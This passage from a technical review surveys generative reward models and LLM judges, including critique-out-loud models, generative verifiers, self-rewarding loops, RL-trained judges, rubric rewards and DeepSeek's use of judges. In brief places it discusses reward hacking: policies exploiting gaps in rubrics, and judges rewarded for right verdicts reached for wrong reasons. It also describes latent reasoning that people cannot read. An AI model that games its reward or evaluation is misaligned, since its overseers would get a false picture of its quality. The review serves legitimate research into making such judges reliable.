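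*Constitutional AI* replies that developers cannot avoid choosing principles. Tens of thousands of human labels also contain principles, but only implicitly, so nobody can read or summarise them. A written list is also easier to correct. Mu and colleagues could fix a badly worded proposition and apply the change to all their data at once, whereas a mistake in the instructions to labellers can mean collecting the labels again. These are good reasons to write the principles down, but they leave open the question of who should write them.

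AI labels can also carry the labelling model's biases into the policy. Lee and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning may then amplify these biases, and say that in fields such as medicine and law, trained human experts should remain the standard. Human labels have biases too, including the preference for agreement that Sharma and colleagues measured. Mu and colleagues recommend checking the grader for bias and combining its judgements with human data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a method for correcting a large set of biased AI labels with a small set of good human ones. Judging each pair of responses in both orders costs less, but it corrects only for position bias and would leave, for example, a bias against an angry tone.

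The last objection is that nobody trained these models to judge. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' critiques with critiques that people wrote about the same answers. Even when the verdict was correct, the critique was flawed 26% of the time for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Another language model made the comparisons, so these figures are approximate.

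The usual reply is that a strong general model judges better than a weaker specialist. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds on *JudgeBench* (2024), a set of difficult comparisons. They counted a verdict as correct only if the judge was right in both orders of the two answers. OpenAI's GPT-5, given only a prompt, scored 84.9%. The best open model trained as a judge, their own FARE-20B, scored 64.3%.

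But training did improve a given model. FARE-20B started as OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B, which scored 59.4% on JudgeBench with prompting alone. On When2Call, a test of judging how models use software tools, training raised the model's score from 61.3% to 76.7%, slightly above GPT-5's 75.8%.

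## Reward models that write a critique before scoring

In 2024 several research groups tried to combine prompted judges with trained reward models. Prompted judges gave reasons, but on RewardBench they generally picked the preferred answer less often than scalar reward models did. Scalar models had to reach a score in a single pass through the network. A model that writes a critique first can use that text when scoring, for example a sentence noting that the second step of a solution drops a minus sign.

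*Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) used other language models to write critiques, which a scalar reward model took as input along with the answer. With a 7-billion-parameter base model, GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised accuracy on RewardBench's Reasoning section from 54.5% to 75.0%, but critiques from a small Llama 2 chat model lowered it to 43.1%. The method also requires running the critique model every time the reward model scores an answer.

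### A scalar layer that reads a critique

Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, trained one model, CLoud, to both write critiques and score answers. CLoud takes a prompt and one answer and writes a critique. A scalar output layer then computes a score from the prompt, answer and critique. The model also keeps its original output layer so it can still generate text.

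Training has three steps:

1. Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model, writes a critique of both answers in each preference pair, and the reward model learns to imitate these critiques.
2. The reward model writes its own critiques of the same answers, which replace the larger model's.
3. The reward model learns to score the answers with its own critiques in view.

The third step minimises

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w, c_w) − r(x, y_l, c_l)) + μ · L_critique

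where c_w and c_l are the critiques of the preferred and rejected answers. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. L_critique is the usual loss for predicting the critiques' text, which keeps the model able to write them, and μ is its weight.

Ankner and colleagues compared CLoud with ordinary scalar reward models trained on the same preference pairs. CLoud's average accuracy on RewardBench was 4.65 percentage points higher with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 5.84 points higher with a 70-billion-parameter one. They also used the reward models to select one of 16 answers to each of Arena-Hard's 500 prompts. The answers selected with CLoud had a win rate only 1.84 points higher with the smaller model and 0.89 points higher with the larger one.

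Llama 3.1 405B labelled the preference pairs for both kinds of model, but only CLoud also trained on critiques that Llama wrote, so some of CLoud's gain may come from this extra training data. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* describes a variant, Critic-RM, that does not need a larger teacher model. The model writes its own critiques, filters out the poor ones, and then learns to write critiques and predict scores together.

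### The probability of "Yes"

At Google DeepMind, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, did without the scalar layer. Their verifier reads a maths problem, one solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" Its score is the probability that the next word is "Yes":

r(x, y) = P("Yes" | x, y, q)

where q is the question. In training, the verifier learns to predict "Yes" after correct solutions and "No" after incorrect ones, exactly as a language model learns to predict any other word.

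In this simplest form, the method is close to a scalar reward model, because the output layer's weights for "Yes" function much like a scalar layer's weights. This version matched or slightly beat a scalar verifier.

Reasoning made a larger difference. In the full version the verifier first writes a step-by-step check of the solution, v, and the probability of "Yes" then depends on that text. Different runs produce different checks, so Zhang and colleagues averaged over K of them, usually 32:

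r(x, y) = (1/K) · Σᵢ P("Yes" | x, y, vᵢ, q)

If four checks give probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.05, the score is their average, 0.675. Counting verdicts would give three out of four even if those three probabilities were barely above 0.5.

In one test problem, someone replaces a $60 cable package with three streaming services. Netflix costs $10, and the other two normally cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying them together. The solution treated "$10 each" as $10 for the pair, so it calculated a discounted price of $8 instead of $16. A scalar verifier gave this solution a score of 0.999, while the generative verifier calculated the correct price and gave it 0.0015.

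The verifier learned this from example checks written by Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model. Zhang and colleagues kept only the checks that reached the right verdict. Because a careless check still has an even chance of doing so, they also gave Gemini a reference solution with the correct final answer, which made mistakes easier to find. They did not give the verifier this reference. They point out that, unlike CLoud, they used no model stronger than the one that wrote the solutions. But they also describe Gemini 1.0 Pro as more capable than the Gemma models they trained as verifiers, so the verifiers did learn from a stronger model.

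The verifiers trained only on the primary-school problems of GSM8K, and their advantage over scalar verifiers grew on harder problems. When choosing among 32 solutions, they reached 91.1% on elementary mathematics, against 90.6% for the scalar verifier, and 53.5% on abstract algebra, against 50%. On MATH they needed only 5 solutions to match the scalar verifier's result with 32, which is 6.4 times fewer. But with 32 checks per solution, the verifier writes 160 texts while the scalar verifier computes 32 numbers, so the method doesn't necessarily save computing power.

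Training a model to write correct solutions as well as check them improved its checking on every task, although too much solution data made its checking worse. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) later used a verifier's confidence as the reward in reinforcement learning, for subjects beyond maths and code. The verifier compares an answer with a reference and learns without written reasoning.

The name "generative verifier" can be misleading. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) classes the method as a generative reward model, but Liu and colleagues class it as semi-scalar because they see token probabilities as a substitute for a scalar layer.

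### Reasoning that ends in a verdict

Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, worked on general requests, where no answer key exists. Their judge reads a prompt and two answers, reasons about them, and ends with A or B. They trained Llama 3.1 8B in several ways:

- **Verdict only.** The judge learns to output the letter of the preferred answer, with no reasoning.
- **STaR-SFT.** The judge writes reasoning for each pair and learns to imitate the reasoning that led to the right letter. STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner, is a 2022 method for learning from one's own successful reasoning.
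- **STaR-DPO.** The judge also learns from its failures. DPO makes reasoning that reached the right letter more likely and reasoning that reached the wrong one less likely.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, once with general requests from the UltraFeedback dataset and once with maths, code and logic from UltraInteract. They tested each judge on new pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench. The reasoning judges' results are majority votes over 32 samples.

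| Judge | UltraFeedback | RewardBench after UltraFeedback | UltraInteract | RewardBench Reasoning after UltraInteract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar (Bradley-Terry) | 73–74% | below 78.9% | about 94% | below 50% |
| Verdict only | 73–74% | 78.9% | about 94% | 70.8% |
| Prompted, no training | 67.8% | 77.8% | 68.8% | 76.6% |
| STaR-DPO | 73.9% | 81.9% | 90.2% | 87.2% |

On data similar to their training data, judges that wrote reasons did no better than scalar models, and on UltraInteract they scored about four points lower. Writing reasons helped on unfamiliar data, most clearly on RewardBench's reasoning problems, where the scalar model did worse than guessing. But on the rest of RewardBench, the judge trained on UltraInteract scored 75.0%, below the untrained model's 78.0%.

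In one test, a user asks for two animals that live in the ocean. One answer is "Dolphin and shark", and the other is a sentence naming three animals. The prompted judge chose the longer answer for its detail, while the STaR-DPO judge chose the shorter one, citing the user's request for two.

STaR-SFT reached only 67.4% on UltraFeedback, no better than prompting, so training the judge on its own successful reasoning helped little there. UltraFeedback's labels come from a language model, although Mahan and colleagues describe their judges as matching human preferences.

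A policy in training needs a number, not a letter. Mahan and colleagues propose comparing each answer with a fixed reference answer to the same prompt. If p is the probability that the judge prefers the new answer, the reward is

r = log(p / (1 − p))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula solved for the difference in scores. An answer that wins 24 of 32 votes has a p of 0.75 and a reward of 1.10. One that wins all 32 would have an infinite reward, so a developer would have to cap it. Mahan and colleagues did not train a policy this way, and they leave the study of reward hacking to later work.

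### Whose reasoning a judge should learn from

CLoud's second step, which replaces the larger model's critiques with the model's own, was essential. When Ankner and colleagues skipped it, the 8-billion-parameter model lost 5.60 points on RewardBench, more than its advantage over the scalar model, and the 70-billion-parameter model lost 3.03. They attribute the losses to the scalar layer being trained on the larger model's critiques but then having to score with the model's own.

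Mahan and colleagues saw something similar. A judge trained to imitate GPT-4's reasoning scored 69.6% on RewardBench, well below the untrained model. Two further rounds of training on its own reasoning raised the score to 78.3%. Judges trained on reasoning from a model that had been given the correct verdict did well on pairs like those in their training data, but worse than the untrained model on RewardBench. The pattern doesn't always hold, though. When the first round used reasoning from Llama 3.1 70B, the two further rounds cut the RewardBench score from 77.1% to 63.4%. Zhang and colleagues trained their verifiers entirely on Gemini's checks, and the verifiers still worked on much harder problems than those they had trained on.

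All three groups measured success by the final choice, which a judge can get right for bad reasons. *EnGRICH* (2026) includes a separate test of the critique. GPT-5.5 turns a person's written feedback on two answers into a checklist of three to seven points, extracts the claims in the judge's critique and matches them one to one with the checklist. The critique's score is

F1 = 2M / (a + h)

where M is the total strength of the matches, a the number of claims in the critique and h the number of points on the checklist. A critique with five claims, three of which fully match a four-point checklist, scores 0.67. Padding it with more claims lowers the score unless they match something.

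### Judges that make their own training data

These judges still needed pairs labeled by people or a larger model. Three projects involving Meta researchers tried to avoid using most of those labels.

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had the policy judge itself. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging that agreed with human rankings. Each round then went as follows:

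1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The policy writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The policy scores every answer out of five, three times, and the program averages the scores.
4. DPO trains the policy to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one.

Two rounds raised the policy's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 9.9% to 20.4%. The policy also became a better judge, although the rounds added no examples of judging. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% of pairs to 80.4% after one round and 81.7% after two. Without the 1,630 examples, agreement had been 65.1%, so the human rankings behind them added 13.6 points, compared with 3 points from the two rounds.

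The average answer also more than doubled in length, from 1,092 to 2,552, which may explain part of the higher win rate. Scores for maths, code and reasoning rose less than those for other subjects. Yuan and colleagues ran no further rounds and expected the improvement to level off.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) attributes that levelling off to the judge receiving no training of its own, and gives the model a third role as meta-judge. The model, this time Llama 3 8B, writes seven answers to each prompt and eleven judgements of each answer. The meta-judge takes the answer whose scores vary most and compares its judgements in pairs. DPO then trains the model to prefer the best judgement to the worst. Over four rounds, the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for the self-rewarding loop with the same control on length.

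The judge's scores soon became too high. The meta-judge preferred the judgement with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones. The meta-judge also favoured whichever judgement came first. The researchers stopped training the judge after the second round and trained only the policy in the last two.

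By the end, the judge agreed with GPT-4 on 57.4% of a fixed set of 170 pairs, compared with 56.0% for the original model, a difference of two or three pairs. On pairs that each judge had selected itself, the meta-rewarding and self-rewarding judges both ended at about 64.5%. The policy's improvement is therefore weak evidence that the judge improved.

*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) trains only the judge and gives it a more reliable training signal. A language model answers a real user's request, then writes a slightly different request and a good answer to that one. The second answer should be a poor reply to the original request, so the first can be labelled as better without a human annotator. The judge writes 15 judgements of each pair, and the program keeps one that picks the right answer, or discards the pair if none does. Each round trains Llama 3 70B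 afresh on the kept judgements from the previous round's judge.

| Test | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, overall | 75.4 | 83.9 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 87.7 | 88.3 |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 58.9 | 69.0 | 75.4 | 79.1 | 80.3 | 84.2 |
| RewardBench, Reasoning | 78.5 | 82.6 | 81.7 | 83.9 | 82.2 | 81.0 |
| Agreement with people on MT-Bench | 77.8 | 79.0 | 78.7 | 78.9 | 77.5 | 78.9 |

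The final judge nearly matched the 88.8 scored by a scalar model built on Llama 3 70B and trained on human labels from HelpSteer2. It beat the 85.6 scored by a judge trained on the same labels with the same method.

Most of the improvement after the first round was on Chat Hard, where some rejected answers respond to a slightly different prompt, as Wang and colleagues' losing answers do. Agreement with people on MT-Bench did not improve after the first round. The later rounds may therefore have taught the judge to spot one kind of fault rather than to judge better in general. However, accuracy on HelpSteer2's test pairs kept rising for a while, from 65.5% at the start to 68.4% after one round and 71.4% after four.

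All of these loops still depend on people. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) observes that such methods remove human labels from different parts of the process but often keep human-written prompts, an initial stage of supervised training or a human-designed judging format. The format can have a large effect, as a different five-point prompt lowered the agreement of Yuan and colleagues' untrained judge from 65.1% to 26.6%. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers mathematical guarantees for self-rewarding training, but its reward is the log-probability the model assigns to its own answer, so the guarantees provide little evidence about loops that depend on written judgements.

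### DeepSeek's objections

Liu and colleagues rejected semi-scalar models because their scores barely change between runs, so averaging adds little. CLoud's original results fit this. Ankner and colleagues averaged the scores from up to 16 critiques per answer, which improved accuracy only on the Reasoning section of RewardBench, by at most 0.70 points for the smaller model and 0.49 for the larger. Best-of-n selection did not improve. Within the Reasoning section, the smaller model gained consistently only on answers of one or two sentences. On longer answers, its accuracy fell after eight critiques. Liu and colleagues trained their own version of CLoud for comparison, and it gained 0.3 points from eight samples.

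These results don't establish the cause, because Ankner and colleagues did not report how much the scores varied. The critiques might instead have repeated the same mistakes, which would also limit a fully generative judge. The objection also doesn't apply well to generative verifiers, although Liu and colleagues put them in the same class. On GSM8K, averaging two checks beat using the single most likely one, and more checks helped further. A check that finds an error can move the probability of "Yes" from near one to near zero, so these scores can vary widely.

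Liu and colleagues argue that pairwise judges cannot rate a single answer on its own, and that their votes lose fine differences because each vote must name a winner. The first point is true by design. Comparing each answer with the same reference answer only partly solves the problem, because two answers that always beat the reference receive the same reward. Comparing every pair among 16 answers takes 120 judgements, or 240 if each pair is judged in both orders.

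Voting worked well for Mahan and colleagues, with 32 votes adding 1.6 points on UltraFeedback and 3.8 to 4.9 on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues gained only 0.4 points on RewardBench from the same number. These tests count only whether the judge picks the labelled winner, so they don't measure whether votes capture how much better one answer is. An answer that is slightly but obviously better could win all 32 votes. Wang and colleagues also had to leave tied votes out of their MT-Bench test because their judge could only choose A or B.

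Scoring answers one at a time has a similar weakness. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports that whole-number scores out of five often produced ties between answers of similar quality, so the method averaged eleven judgements of each answer. After training, the judge began to give scores such as 4.75, against its instructions.

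## Judges trained to reason and to grade by rubric

A program can check a judge's choice against the label on a preference pair, much as it checks a maths answer, so the method that trained DeepSeek-R1 to reason can also train judges. Several groups began doing this in April and May 2025. A second approach, which spread from that year, gives each prompt its own weighted checklist.

### Reinforcement learning for judges

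*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train judges with 3 and 7 billion parameters to reason about two answers and then score each from 1 to 10. A judgement receives 2 points for scoring the better answer higher and loses 1.5 otherwise. It can also receive up to 1 point for scores close to the labelled ones, 0.2 for a gap at least as wide as the labelled gap, and 1 for following the format. If the labelled scores are 8 and 5, a judgement of 8 and 6 receives 3.6 points, while one of 5 and 8 receives −0.5.

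On the PandaLM test, the larger judge agreed with human labels 78.3% of the time, about as often as DeepSeek-R1 (78.7%), a far larger model. Chen and colleagues also tried a small bonus for reasoning longer than 120 tokens. Agreement stayed the same, but the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 75.1 to 71.3.

In *J1* (2025), Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues at Meta turned prompts with and without checkable answers into judging tasks with a known correct verdict. Their judges learned to list criteria, write their own reference answers and recheck each answer's correctness. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes judges trained by reinforcement learning without example reasoning to imitate.

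### The RM-R1 recipe

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, gave their judges such examples first. They began with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, with 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters, and trained them in two stages:

1. A stronger model, such as OpenAI's o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote reasoning to justify the labelled choice. The judge learned to imitate about 8,700 of these examples.
2. The judge wrote its own judgements, which earned 1 for the right verdict and −1 for the wrong one. GRPO, with a KL penalty, made the successful judgements more likely.

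The prompt instructs the judge to first classify each request as reasoning, which includes maths and code, or as something else. For reasoning requests, the judge solves the problem itself and compares the answers with its solution. For other requests, it writes a rubric, weights each criterion, explains the weights and then compares the answers.

In one example, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. RM-R1's rubric weights accuracy at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30%, clarity at 20% and helpfulness at 10%. The model rejects a bare list of 11 symptoms partly on the grounds that vision loss is not typical of the disease, which is mistaken, since vision problems are a well-known complication.

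Like RM-R1's training, DeepSeek-GRM's training method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning, rewards correct verdicts and has the judge write its own criteria. But DeepSeek-GRM scores each answer and can combine several runs, while RM-R1 writes one longer judgement that only picks the better of two answers. RM-R1 also learned from the reasoning of stronger models.

The table compares the 32-billion-parameter judges with DeepSeek-GRM. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model recognises better content despite differences in style.

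| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, trained to give only a verdict | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, imitation stage only | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 |
| RM-R1, both stages | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |
| RM-R1, built on a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM (27 billion parameters), single run | 86.0 | – | 69.0 |

RM-R1 beat DeepSeek-GRM by 5.4 points on RewardBench and 4.0 on RMB. These gaps are weak evidence of which training method is better, because DeepSeek-GRM started from an older model, Google's Gemma 2, and was trained on different data. INF-ORM, a scalar model with 70 billion parameters, scored higher than RM-R1 on RewardBench (95.1) but lower on RM-Bench (70.9) and RMB (70.5).

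In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (January 2026), Wang and colleagues compared similar judges on seven newer benchmarks. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 66.7% with prompting alone. The Reward Reasoning Model and RM-R1 judges built on it averaged 70.1% and 70.4%, and the scalar model INF-ORM averaged 71.8%. Reinforcement learning improved the judges, but they still did not outperform the best scalar models overall.

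### Where long reasoning helps

In the DeepSeek-GRM paper, Liu and colleagues reported that long reasoning helped reward models mainly on reasoning tasks, and much of the later evidence supports this. RM-R1 scored almost five points higher on RM-Bench when it was built on a model that had been distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and already reasoned at length. Its results were especially strong in maths and code. But its score fell on RMB, which covers everyday requests. The drop was much larger for the 7-billion-parameter version, from 66.4 to 55.1.

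JudgeLRM's advantage over a judge trained only by imitation was also larger in categories where more requests needed reasoning, though there were only five categories. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of JudgeLRM built on a newer Qwen model scored 86.4% on RM-Bench's maths section but only 54.2% on its chat section, little better than guessing.

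A judge of everyday requests still seems to benefit from writing out its reasons, but less from training that extends its reasoning. On RMB, RM-R1 scored 7.1 points higher than the same base model trained to give only a verdict. Most of that advantage appeared in the imitation stage. Reinforcement learning then added 1.0 point on RMB, compared with 2.4 on RewardBench and 2.8 on RM-Bench.

### A checklist for each prompt

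A rubric can also score a policy's answers directly. Anisha Gunjal and colleagues popularised this in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which extends reinforcement learning to subjects where no program can check the answer. OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards had already combined yes-or-no statements in a weighted sum, but those statements came from a general safety policy. Here each prompt has its own list, and a language model checks which criteria an answer meets. In its usual form the reward is

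r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and cᵢ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not.

Suppose a user asks how to treat a minor burn, and the rubric has three criteria: the answer recommends cool running water (weight 5), explains when to see a doctor (weight 3) and warns against using ice (weight 2). An answer that meets only the first and third criteria scores (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7.

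Some rubrics also list faults, with negative weights. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), which uses rubrics to score a policy's reasoning, rescales the weighted sum s by its lowest and highest possible values:

r = (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min)

If the third criterion is instead "recommends butter", with a weight of −2, the sum can range from −2 to 8. An answer that recommends both cool water and butter has a sum of 3 and a reward of 0.5. It would get 0.7 without the butter. An irrelevant answer still gets 0.2, which does no harm under GRPO because each answer is compared only with others to the same prompt.

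### Who writes the rubric

Human experts can include requirements that a model would miss, but they need to write a new list for every prompt, which is slow and expensive. A model can write rubrics for thousands of prompts in advance. OpenRubrics, released in 2025, is a collection of rubrics written this way, filtered to keep only those that lead a judge to the labelled preference. Developers can inspect such rubrics before training begins, and the judge applies the same criteria to every answer to a prompt. DeepSeek also used rubrics in training its V3.2 and V4 models.

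A rubric written in advance may be incomplete, and Liu and colleagues warn in their survey that policies can exploit the gaps. One remedy is to change the rubric as the policy changes. The Allen Institute for AI did this in 2025 when training DR Tulu, a model that writes long research reports. The rubrics also incorporated information the model had found while searching.

Judges such as DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 write their criteria for each comparison. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is often necessary, because the criteria that matter may depend on how the two answers differ. But a judge that has seen both answers can choose criteria that favour the one it already prefers.

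The available scores do not show which source of rubrics is best. An 8-billion-parameter judge from the OpenRubrics project averaged 76.3 across RewardBench and RM-Bench, and the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1, which writes its own rubrics, averaged 77.7, but the two had different base models and training data.

### Right verdicts for bad reasons

A judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time. If a judge reasons soundly and chooses correctly on 60% of pairs, and guesses on the rest, it will be right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its rewarded judgements will be guesses. Rewarding only the final answer is much safer in maths, where a guess is rarely right.

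A judge can choose the right answer but give a flawed critique. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a judge compares two explanations of the French Revolution, calls both accurate, and chooses the right one because of its structure. A human critic chose the same answer because the other wrongly blamed the revolution mainly on Louis XVI's weakness. On a set of human-labelled pairs, 44% of the correct verdicts from a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 came with flawed critiques, a higher share than for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

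Training can make a judge better at choosing the winner but worse at assessing individual criteria. Chen, Zhao and colleagues trained a judge to compare two answers on several criteria before choosing one. When they rewarded only the final choice, the judge's accuracy in choosing the winner rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, but its accuracy on individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In the *RIGHTDIFF* experiments, the share of judgements that were right but didn't match the evidence behind people's choices rose from 10.8% to 22.5%.

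### Learning from human critiques

Wang and colleagues addressed this by rewarding critiques that make the same main points as a person's. GPT-5 mini extracts the main arguments from both critiques and measures their overlap with an F1 score. The judge receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, plus a bonus if the F1 score is above 0.5, but no reward for a wrong verdict, however good its critique.

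The human critique makes this check much easier. On 49 critiques the researchers labelled by hand, GPT-5 mini was right 86% of the time when it compared them with human critiques, but 49% when it assessed them directly.

Few preference pairs come with human critiques, so the team also trained a meta reward model to predict the reward on other pairs, and kept updating it as the judge changed. Simply giving the bonus on some pairs and not on others worked worse than rewarding verdicts alone. With the meta reward model, a 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 63.4% on the seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% for verdict-only training. (The paper gives 64.8%, but that average leaves out one benchmark.)

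*EnGRICH* (October 2026) keeps more of the detail in human critiques. An outside language model turns the critiques into checklists, and these teach a second model to write a checklist from the request and the two answers alone. A third model marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. The critique's score is

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m, u and e are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points. With two matched, one missing and one incorrect, the score is 0.57. If the incorrect point were missing instead, the score would be 0.67, so a false claim costs more than an omission.

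GRPO gets no training signal when every judgement in a group is wrong. In that case, EnGRICH gives the judge the marked checklist, without revealing the right verdict, and asks it to revise one of the judgements. If the revision reaches the right verdict, it replaces the original in the group.

The researchers used 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 with only a label. They also reran the January method on the same data:

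| Average accuracy on seven benchmarks | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| January method | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

The January method made almost no difference here, although its creators might have tuned it better. On the larger model, removing EnGRICH's reward for critiques raised the share of correct verdicts with unreliable critiques from 17.1% to 25.8%.

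### Checking the steps of a judgement

Two methods from November 2026, both with Qiyuan Chen as first author, check the evaluation that precedes the verdict. STEP-GRM, from *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, uses a separate model to compare the two answers on one criterion at a time. This model is not shown the judge's other criteria or final choice. The judge earns up to 1 point for agreeing with the separate model, as much as for the right verdict. For example, if a judge rightly chooses A and claims that A wins on all four criteria, but the separate model finds that A wins two, B wins one and one is tied, the judge earns half a point for its evaluation. During training, reference rubrics also guide the judge towards relevant criteria.

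STEP-GRM raised accuracy on individual criteria from 54.3% with verdict-only training to 65.8%, and accuracy on the final choice from 74.9% to 76.7%. Gains on standard benchmarks were smaller. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the average score on RewardBench and RM-Bench rose from 78.3 to 79.7.

RightDiff has the judge first list the differences between the answers and mark which ones matter. The judge then turns those into criteria, compares the answers on each one and gives a verdict. For the training examples, the model that wrote the criteria was given the list of differences but not the answers, which made it harder to tailor the criteria to a preferred answer.

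In reinforcement learning, RightDiff multiplies the reward for the verdict by the share of the reference evidence that the judge found. A correct verdict gets a reward of 0.5 if the judge found half the evidence and 0 if it found none. The January method and EnGRICH still give a lucky guess a reward of 1. RightDiff also limits how many of the judge's claims it counts. Without that limit, the average number of differences the judge listed rose from 3.3 to 8.1.

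RightDiff reduced the share of judgements that were right without matching evidence from 22.5% with verdict-only training to 4.6%, and raised accuracy from 75.1% to 77.7%. The drop in judgements without matching evidence is partly to be expected, because the test measures nearly the same thing as the training reward. A language model also prepared the reference evidence for the test, using pairs on which human annotators had agreed.

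### Making written judgements cheaper

All these judges write hundreds of tokens before each verdict. *Judging in Latent Space* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of that text with a shorter sequence of numerical representations. A language model normally chooses one token at each step and uses it as input for the next. The paper's judge, LatentGRM, instead uses a weighted mixture of the most likely tokens. It learns from written evaluations that another model has compressed into such mixtures, each standing for about eight tokens.

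Yuan and colleagues compared LatentGRM with a judge that wrote out its evaluations in full. Both used the same 8-billion-parameter base model and training data. With five votes per pair, LatentGRM averaged 69.0% on eight tests and the other judge averaged 68.1%. On the four tests where they measured speed, LatentGRM needed about one-ninth as many steps and ran 6.1 to 7.0 times faster. These timings exclude writing the rubrics, which a separate model had prepared for both judges.

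LatentGRM can use the steps it saves to take more votes. On RewardBench's Chat Hard section, a single written judgement took an average of 582 steps and was right 69.8% of the time. With five votes, LatentGRM took about 322 steps in total and was right 73.0% of the time.

People cannot read the mixtures, so Yuan and colleagues trained another model to turn them back into text. That model recovered almost perfectly which criteria each answer had met, but this test used mixtures made from written evaluations, not ones that LatentGRM produced while judging.

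They also tested whether LatentGRM's own mixtures carry information about the criteria. They changed one criterion to favour a particular answer, saved the mixtures LatentGRM produced, and then gave it those mixtures with the original rubric. The odds of choosing the favoured answer typically rose about 16-fold, so the mixtures affect the verdict, even though nobody can check the reasoning in them directly.

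## Generative judges in the training of released models

DeepSeek was using its own language model as a judge before it published DeepSeek-GRM in April 2025. DeepSeek-V3, the 671-billion-parameter model released in December 2024, supplied some of the feedback for its own training. By the release of DeepSeek-V4 in April 2026, generative judges had replaced scalar reward models for tasks that a program cannot check. It is harder to establish how much DeepSeek-GRM contributed to this change.

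### Rules, a reward model and votes in DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek scored V3's answers with fixed rules wherever it could, as it later did for R1, because a policy cannot easily manipulate such rules. For other questions, it trained a reward model, starting from a version of V3 fine-tuned on example answers. If a question had a free-form reference answer, the reward model judged whether the response matched it. For creative writing, the model judged the response given only the request. Its preference data included both the reward and the reasoning that led to it, which DeepSeek hoped would reduce reward hacking. DeepSeek did not specify whether the reward model wrote out its score or computed it with a scalar layer, so the model could have been generative or semi-scalar.

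DeepSeek also had V3 itself judge open-ended answers several times and used the result of the vote as feedback, an approach modelled on *Constitutional AI*. On RewardBench, V3 scored 87.0 with one judgement and 89.6 with a majority vote of six, slightly above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best result of 88.7. Voting helped most on Reasoning, where the score rose from 84.3 to 89.2, and made no difference on Chat. DeepSeek credited this feedback with a large improvement in subjective evaluations, but gave no results for V3 trained without it.

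DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025 and was trained with a scalar reward model for helpfulness, so DeepSeek did not move steadily from scalar scores to written judgements.

### A rubric for each prompt in DeepSeek-V3.2

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that its main reinforcement learning stage used rule-based rewards, a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language for reasoning tasks and for agent tasks, where the model uses tools over many steps. For general tasks, DeepSeek used a generative reward model with a separate rubric for each prompt. The paper does not explain who wrote the rubrics, how the judge combined the criteria or whether the judge had any special training.

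This stage combined reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences, and lasted thousands of steps. In training R1, DeepSeek had used preference-based rewards for 400 steps. DeepSeek did not publish how many of the new stage's steps used the new judge.

The report also gives a simpler form of GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. The change matters particularly for scores from a judge. If a judge gives four answers 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.74, dividing by the standard deviation gives the last answer an advantage of 1.73, even though the gap of 0.04 may be noise. The only right answer in a group of four gets the same advantage when right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. Without the division, the two advantages are 0.03 and 0.75.

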